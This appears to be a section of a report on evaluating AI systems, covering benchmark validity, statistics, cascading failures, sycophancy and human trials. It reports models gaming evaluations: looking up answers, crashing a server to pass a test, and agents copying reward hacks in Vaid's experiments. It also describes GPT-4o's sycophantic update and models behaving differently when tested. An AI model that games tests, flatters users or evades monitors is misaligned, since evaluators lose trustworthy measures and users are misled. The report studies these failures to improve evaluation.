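A model trained on leaked test items will score higher on them than on new items of the same difficulty, so its score will overstate its ability. An agent can also look up answers during the test, which leaves traces in the transcript. In late 2025 NIST's AI centre searched its old transcripts and found that GPT-5 had obtained three flags on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, from solutions posted online. The models in that review were all older than those AISI tested in 2026.

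Keeping test items secret reduces the problem, but it also makes a test harder for outsiders to check. NIST started a testing programme called AITE that uses secret items in July 2026, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports.

A score can also fail to measure the skill it is meant to measure. On CVE-Bench, an agent is supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, and the grader checks whether the server ends up in a certain state. GPT-4o passed one task without using the flaw, by sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding. On five of 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, o4-mini's code passed the tests but did not properly fix the problem.

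Five tasks out of 498 change a score by only one percentage point. NIST's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks, so each loophole could change the score by almost seven points. Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. NIST warns that reading a few transcripts may miss such rare behaviour, and recommends using AI tools to search every transcript.

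A benchmark score can also fail to measure the intended ability without any cheating. Schwartz and colleagues criticise the use of college admission tests and professional examinations on models, because the people who wrote those tests had a different purpose. The writers of a bar examination, for example, assume that candidates have ordinary human abilities, so they don't test for them. An evaluator can look for this problem by reading the test items and checking whether the score predicts anything outside the benchmark.

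Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, for instance by rewording instructions, allowing more reasoning or providing better tools. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Signs of it include a large jump in the score after a small change in the instructions, and transcripts full of refusals or misunderstood questions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, adds that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on how a company hosts it. Evaluators should therefore record who hosted the model and compare their first results with published ones.

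Too much tuning on the test items makes the score too high. To prevent this, the International Network suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts. Evaluators try out ideas on two to five items, adjust the settings on 70 to 80 percent of the items, and use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. The Network calls failing to separate these parts one of the most common and consequential mistakes. With a small benchmark, the division leaves few items for the final score, such as 40 to 60 out of 200.

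Automated graders make mistakes, which people can find by grading a sample of the same replies and checking for disagreements. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the key for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When an agent solved one of the affected tasks and was confident in its answer, the grader marked it wrong, so the agent appeared overconfident. After the researchers removed the known errors, nearly all the same agents scored better at predicting their own success, so much of their apparent overconfidence had come from the grading.

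Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and they may suspect this even if the transcript never mentions a test. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

### How much a pass rate can show

Even a sound benchmark contains only a sample of the questions people might ask. Suppose the classroom chatbot solves 170 of 200 algebra problems, a pass rate *p* of 0.85. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from one sample of *n* problems to another, is

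√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 80 to 90 percent. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new problems, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many problems.

Suppose a rival chatbot solves 88 percent of a different set of 200 problems. The interval for the difference between the two chatbots runs from the rival being about 4 percentage points worse to about 10 points better. This is not enough evidence for a school to choose the rival. Giving both chatbots the same problems and comparing their results on each one would usually show whether one is better with fewer problems.

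Adding new items helps more than repeating old ones. Forty problems run five times each also produce 200 results, but if the chatbot always succeeds or always fails on a given problem, the repeats add no information, and the margin of error is about 11 points on each side instead of 5. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item and separates it from random variation between runs. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method measured the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

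The usual formula breaks down when nothing fails. With a pass rate of 1, the standard error is zero, which would imply certainty after even a handful of trials. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *f*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance is only 5 percent:

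(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In a school district whose pupils send 10,000 messages a day, that would still allow up to 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure. The approximation is poor for very small tests. For ten trials it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

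The rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80 percent of them, the bound after 300 trials with no detected failures rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25 percent. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300. The rule also doesn't apply to 300 failed attacks by a red team, because red teams choose attacks for their chance of success and learn from each attempt. Their attacks are therefore not a random sample, and a real attacker may think of a better one.

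### From the model to the assembled system

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that evaluators usually test either the model or the finished application, and so miss how the components in between affect one another. A component may be a set of standing instructions, a filter, a database or a user's saved preferences. A cascade occurs when one component's output changes what the next one does. Components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects.

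The main example is a chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health. A worker writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The message passes through several components, each of which could do well when tested alone.

| Component | What it does | What a separate test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company database | Retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights | Accurate records can make a passing remark look alarming |
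| Outside classification service | Judges that the worker is in a mental health crisis | The vendor's test messages may not come with such records |
| Company server | Passes on a crisis intervention plan | The server works correctly and passes on the mistake |
| Open-weight language model | Writes a therapeutic reply that addresses the crisis | The reply suits the plan but not the worker |

By the end, the system has turned a moment of stress into a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Testing the language model for harmful replies would not reveal the problem, because its reply is kind and appropriate to a crisis. Testing the whole application might reveal the unnecessary report, but it would not show which combination of components caused it.

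This sequence is a component cascade. It is also a stakeholder cascade, because different organisations control different components and each sees little of the rest. The classification vendor may not know that its verdict leads to a formal report, and the employer cannot see how the vendor reached that verdict. The developer of the language model may not know that this chatbot exists. If the worker complains, each organisation can truthfully say that its own part worked as intended. Publishing the model's weights would not solve the problem, since the database and the classification service would remain closed.

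Neumann and Singh give no failure rates for the hypothetical example, but invented rates can show how errors combine. Suppose each of the four components handles 95 percent of messages correctly, and the outcome is right only if all four do. If their errors are independent, the outcome is right for 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of messages and wrong for about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for each component.

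The four separate test results are compatible with anything from 5 percent of outcomes being wrong, if every component fails on the same awkward messages, to 20 percent, if no two components ever fail on the same message. Multiplying the results assumes that the components fail independently, and it gives a figure close to the worst case.

With safeguards, assuming that errors are independent leads evaluators to underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the classification service wrongly flags 5 percent of workers who are not in crisis, and the company adds a second program that must confirm each alert before anyone files a report. Tested separately, the second program wrongly confirms alerts for 10 percent of workers who are not in crisis. If the errors were independent, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, of these workers would be reported unnecessarily. But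 both programs read the same messages about deadlines, so messages that cause an error in the first are likely to cause one in the second. If the second program confirms 60 percent of the first one's false alarms, the rate is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percent. Among 1,000 workers who are not in crisis, that means 30 unnecessary reports instead of five.

The evaluator should therefore measure how often the second program approves an alert that the first got wrong. This requires running the assembled system end to end and recording every component's output. The evaluator can then change one component at a time, for instance by sending the same messages through with the database switched off. If unnecessary reports become much rarer, the retrieved messages were contributing to them. The test set should also include messages from people who really are in crisis, since the system may miss them without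 the retrieved context.

Such tests go out of date when any supplier changes its component, and they are even harder to do for agents, which may choose different tools each time they run. Neumann and Singh call for methods that trace data across organisations, but they propose a research agenda and do not test any method. Until such methods exist, an assessor can at least ask each supplier what its component receives and passes on, and how the supplier will announce changes.

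### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

The most detailed official guidance on these tests is AI 800-2, a draft that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation released for public comment in January 2026. The center, which was using the name CAISSI by October 2026, is the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems.

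Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that evaluators should begin by writing down what they want to measure and how someone will use the result. They should also record whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. A school choosing a chatbot might write that it wants to know how well pupils will learn algebra, but that the benchmark measures how often the chatbot solves problems correctly, which is only a proxy for learning. This record would make it harder to present a 90 percent score as evidence of learning.

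Evaluators should treat models comparably, since a model may score higher simply because it had more computing time to reason. They should also keep conditions close to real use, control costs and guard against cheating. NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially consequential, because an agent may find the answers online. But cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic if people will use the product with web search. An evaluator might instead block only the sites that carry the answers, or write new items that no site discusses.

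Reports should give confidence intervals or standard errors and should not claim more than the benchmark covers. NIST (2026) plans to publish AITE scores with measures of uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to also treat reliability as a separate aim, with repeated runs, reworded requests and reports on the worst failures as well as the average. Their case is strongest for agents that act without supervision. A person can correct a drafting assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, but the same rate would be alarming in software that issues refunds by itself.

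According to Smith, the draft also describes benchmarks as working best when tasks are structured, stable and easy to verify, and less well when tasks are subjective, keep changing or involve people. Much of what happens in a classroom falls into the second group. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a separate draft published in August 2026, covers the evaluation of whole systems. Using its four-stage method, an organisation works out its own goals and then assembles a series of tests, called events, to produce data on the concepts it cares about. For the employee chatbot, one event could send ordinary complaints about work through the assembled system and count how many end in a formal report.

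## Why first-order results miss later consequences

A chatbot can pass every test of its outputs and still do harm, because those tests hold fixed several things that change after release. Users become familiar with the system and change their habits. The system goes from handling a few thousand test messages to billions of real ones, many from people who return every day. Other software starts to process its output, and organisations take on extra work or rewrite their rules.

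### People respond to what they read

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how it affects people's judgement. In the more realistic of their two experiments, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In half the conditions, the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and in the other half it did not. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to the other one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, where participants read a made-up dilemma and a ready-made reply, that willingness fell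 by 28 percent.

A flattering reply may contain nothing false or forbidden, so it could easily pass a test for harmful content. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the chatbot. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. They also compared one chatbot with another, so they do not show whether a friend would have given better advice.

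Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. User approval, which companies commonly treat as a sign that a product works, rose along with the harm.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and was withdrawing by April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

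The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together, the two accounts describe four kinds of check before release.

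| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test messages) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Live comparison with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
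| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly off |

None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Accounts differ slightly on how clear the testers' warnings were. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for the model's tone had opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave good metrics more weight than a few people's impressions.

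At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints began right away. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and not all of them involved this update.

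The failure was partly due to a missing first-order test. Evaluators can send a model messages that describe bad plans and count how often it praises them, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. The flaw in the live comparison is harder to fix. It recorded real users' approval, which flattery increases, so adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

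OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the live comparison looks good. Other changes included an early trial for volunteers and public notes on each update's known limitations.

The next major model did better on the new measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 percent rarer for free users and 75 percent rarer for paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline improvement may partly reflect the model learning the grader's criteria. The live figures are more convincing, but they also measure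 only the replies, not their effects on the people who read them.

The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### Small effects accumulate

OpenAI might have learned more from a longer comparison than from a larger one, because the appeal of a very friendly chatbot fades over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five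 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first session, people who used the warmer versions rated them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than people who used the colder versions rated theirs. Ratings then fell by 0.17 points per session for the warmer versions and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones. Nobody could detect a change that small in one session, but over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, it narrowed the gap by about 7 points, to 4.

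Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants' sadness at ending the conversations rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, even as people felt less understood. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the approaching end of the study may partly explain it. A one-session test would still have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold, and it could not have detected growing attachment.

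Most benchmarks for generative AI are shorter still. Schwartz and colleagues point out that they score independent pairs of questions and answers. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe over-reliance as building up over thousands of everyday interactions. They doubt that scripted test conversations can reveal it, because the scripts remove the variation in how people behave.

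### Rare events become common

Tests can also miss failures that are too rare to show up until many people use a model. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one message in a million. A test with 1,000 messages would have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one such reply, but a billion messages would produce about 1,000.

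The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the probability of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to show that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures after release. The ratio between the models' failure rates also changes if evaluators count every reply that was not a refusal as a failure, instead of only the harmful ones.

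Evaluators can estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad reply, even if the model nearly always refuses. They then fit a curve to the ten queries most likely to produce one and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives bad replies more often, and using the results to estimate their probability in the original.

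Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that later queries will resemble the tested ones. That assumption can fail if people change how they use a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than it had seen a year earlier.

The best-known figures on such conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied that share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

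800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, that would mean at least 1.35 million people a week. Multiplying this figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

This figure is the share of users who show a sign, not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. The estimate is also sensitive to small detection errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users show a sign, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else, or about 700 people. Counting the flags would then give 0.15 percent, when the true share is 0.10 percent.

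Multiplying the 1.2 million by a failure rate would not give a reliable count of the people who get a bad reply each week. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 model gave compliant replies 91 percent of the time, which would put the count at 108,000. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health topics also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

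To estimate harm, an assessor would need the failure rate in ordinary conversations and the effects of both bad and good replies. As a hypothetical example, if 1 percent of the 1.2 million people get a bad reply, and a bad reply raises the chance of serious harm by one in 100, bad replies cause 120 additional harms. If a good reply lowers that chance by one in 10,000, the other 1,188,000 people suffer about 119 fewer. The totals almost cancel, although the people harmed are not the people helped. Doubling either effect would make the net result clearly harmful or clearly beneficial, depending on which one doubled, and the prevalence figure doesn't measure either effect.

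### Agents that copy one another

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the average number of failures, even when failures are linked, but only if the rate stays the same. When AI agents share their work, one failure can raise the rate for all the others. Vaid (2026) studied this with reward hacking, which means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

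Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

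When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of these agents, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated.

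Exposure to a teammate's cheat had a much larger effect.

| Situation | Cheating without exposure | Cheating after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Team record shows an accepted cheat | 4% | 94% |
| New problem with an empty record, same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheats | 2% | 44% |

Rejecting cheats did not stop agents who later saw them from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents apparently treat the word "accepted" in the record as permission, and also learn a working method from it, which remains visible after a rejection. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the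 system had already accepted.

Vaid built 12 networks in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent over three further rounds. Warnings from planted honest agents held it to 12 percent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

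Whether agents cheat more after seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. The OpenAI models all cheated more, including gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for 16,129 of the agents, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates should not be applied to agents doing other work, such as accounting. Even in other settings, though, a low failure rate for an agent tested alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. Evaluators can check how it is affected with little effort by letting it read other agents' graded work.

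### Institutions get congested or adapt

People who process a system's output have limited time, and past a certain point each additional item does much more damage than the ones before it. A team that can assess ten reports a day has no lasting backlog if nine arrive daily. If eleven arrive, the backlog grows by one a day and reaches 250 after a year of 250 working days. The reports may be equally good in both cases, so a test of their quality cannot distinguish the two. The volunteers who maintain curl had this problem when AI-assisted reports multiplied, and they adapted by handling minor flaws in public, a change that no score on a bug-finding benchmark could have predicted.

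Congestion can also disable a safeguard. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. A reviewer might judge every conversation correctly and still reach an urgent one too late.

There is less evidence from ordinary offices. Schwartz and Waters cite a field study of a workplace where employees using generative AI worked on several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties and found their work more intense and fragmented. Managers judging by the tool's capabilities might have expected it to free up time. One workplace cannot show how common this is, but it shows how a correct estimate of what the tool can do may lead to a wrong estimate of what it will do for the organisation.

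### When inability rules out harm

Developers have a good answer to much of this, which is that a system cannot cause a harm that requires an ability it lacks. If a chatbot cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter how many people ask, how much they trust it or how long they talk to it. This holds whatever the users' motives, and even if someone bypasses the filters. For a harm of this kind, a convincing negative result on a capability test is better evidence than any amount of observation after release.

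A low score does not by itself rule out a risk. It may reflect weak elicitation, and a model that cannot finish a task may still supply the one step that a skilled person was missing. In Vaid's experiments, showing lone agents an unattributed snippet of working cheat code raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so the lower rate was not due to an inability to cheat.

A weaker model would presumably cause more of the harms that come from error, such as when a chatbot harms pupils by leaving a required topic out of a quiz. Harms that come from misplaced trust require very little ability. Praising a bad business plan is easy, and the flattering version of GPT-4o scored well on everything OpenAI tested. A large volume of output can also do damage whatever its quality. For example, curl's team had to read even the reports it rejected.

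For each pathway to harm, an assessor can ask whether the harm would still occur if the system were much less capable. If not, a low score on a sound capability test can rule out that pathway. Otherwise, the assessor needs evidence about users, scale of use and institutions, even if the score is low.

A high score does not establish harm either. Claude Opus 5.5 very probably could have written the forbidden code in Vaid's experiments, since it identified the faulty test every time, but it did not. Attackers have exploited hardly any of the software flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Knowledge is only one of several requirements for making a biological weapon, and trials with people are needed to test whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

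When OpenAI released GPT-5, it classed the reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That is a reasonable precaution when the possible harm is so large. But the classification was a decision made under uncertainty, and an assessor who treats it as a measured effect in a risk estimate would be claiming more than OpenAI did.

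## Running trials with people

Evaluators who want to know whether a system changes what people learn, do or feel have to study people using it. The strongest way to do this is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the system. Pupils who choose to use a chatbot may be keener than their classmates, or further behind, and either difference could affect their marks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap too large to be luck is very probably an effect of the system.

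A field test is looser: evaluators observe people using a system under realistic conditions, with or without a comparison group. Field tests are good for learning how people use a product and where they get stuck, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the same people would have done just as well with a web search. When a trial includes that comparison, the system's uplift is how much better people perform with it than with the best alternative.

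### Choosing the comparison and the outcome

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI maths tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial covered about fifty classes from the ninth to the eleventh grade and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. It compared two tutors that both ran on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had extra instructions, with input from teachers, to guide pupils with hints instead of giving them answers. A control group had only textbooks and other traditional materials, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school that led the study.

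During practice, pupils with GPT Base earned grades 48 percent higher than those of the control group, which had no AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor earned grades 127 percent higher. The researchers then tested everyone without the tools. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm, but its pupils lost the lead they had held in practice.

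An evaluator who looked only at the practice grades would have recommended both tools. Those grades measured what pupils could do with a chatbot's help, rather than what they had learned, which was tested in the later exam. To study over-reliance or lost skills, an assessor therefore needs to measure at least once how people perform without the system.

The trial needed all three groups. Both tutors used GPT-4, so the difference between them came from their design, and a test of GPT-4 alone could not have revealed it. Without the control group, the researchers would have learned that GPT Tutor was better than GPT Base, but not that GPT Base was worse than a textbook. A school repeating the trial today would probably want a fourth group using a free chatbot, since that is the realistic alternative for many pupils.

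Asking people whether a tool helped them is much easier than measuring its effect, but their answers can be wrong even about whether it helped or hindered them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 16 software developers run by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

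Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues used time as the outcome because AI can make developers write more lines of code, or split one job into several, without getting more done. They also fixed the list of tasks before the coin flips, so nobody could redefine a task to suit the tool. The developers reported their own times, but reporting how long a task took is easier than judging how long it would have taken otherwise. The result applies to experts working on large projects they knew well, and the researchers caution against extending it to other settings or later models.

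Assigning tasks instead of people lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, so a small group can produce a fairly precise result. This design works only if the effect ends when the person stops using the tool. If months of AI use had weakened the developers' skills, they would have been slower on the tasks without AI too, and the comparison would not have shown the loss. Trials of lasting effects need to assign people, classes or whole organisations.

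### Choosing the participants and the duration

The participants should resemble the people at the start of the risk pathway. A trial of a homework chatbot should recruit pupils of the right age from several schools, including some who would rather not use it. A trial of whether AI helps amateurs with laboratory biology should recruit amateurs. Finding suitable people is slow and expensive, which is one reason for shared test panels like those of FRAME, an initiative for evaluating AI in real use.

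Loneliness and emotional dependence are harder to study in trials, because the people most at risk may use a chatbot far more than a typical volunteer does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

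By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised less with other people. The researchers acknowledge that, because everyone used a chatbot, these changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the time of year. A group without a chatbot would have shown how much loneliness and socialising changed anyway.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. However, the time they spent was not randomly assigned. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have used the chatbot more as a result.

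The comparison between text and voice is stronger because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those with either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those with text. But adjusting for time weakens the comparison. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day and people with text for 4.35, so matching them on time can mean comparing unusually talkative text users with ordinary voice users. An evaluator who wants the total effect of adding a voice should compare everyone in each group without adjusting for time, so that the result includes the effect of the extra minutes.

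The average participant talked to the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial is therefore little help in understanding people who use a chatbot for hours a day. To study them, researchers could recruit heavy users and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for a month.

A trial also has to last long enough for the habit being studied to form and have consequences. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, for example, attachment grew slowly. For a trial of how pupils are affected by losing algebra practice, a school term seems a sensible minimum, with a test at the end and another some months later to see whether they catch up.

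### How many people a trial needs

A trial with too few participants can easily miss a real effect. This happened in the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

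Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helped or hurt. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances of success by about three-quarters or made them more than two and a half times as large.

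The researchers had planned for far more successes. The number of people a trial needs depends on the rate of the outcome without the system (*p*₁), the rate with it (*p*₂), and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For a power of 80 percent and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

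The 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator contains the difference to be detected. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. For those rates, the formula gives 66 people per group. Their own calculation, which aimed for 90 percent power, gave about 75.

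In the event, only 6.6 percent succeeded without AI. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a doubling of that rate, to 13.2 percent:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317.

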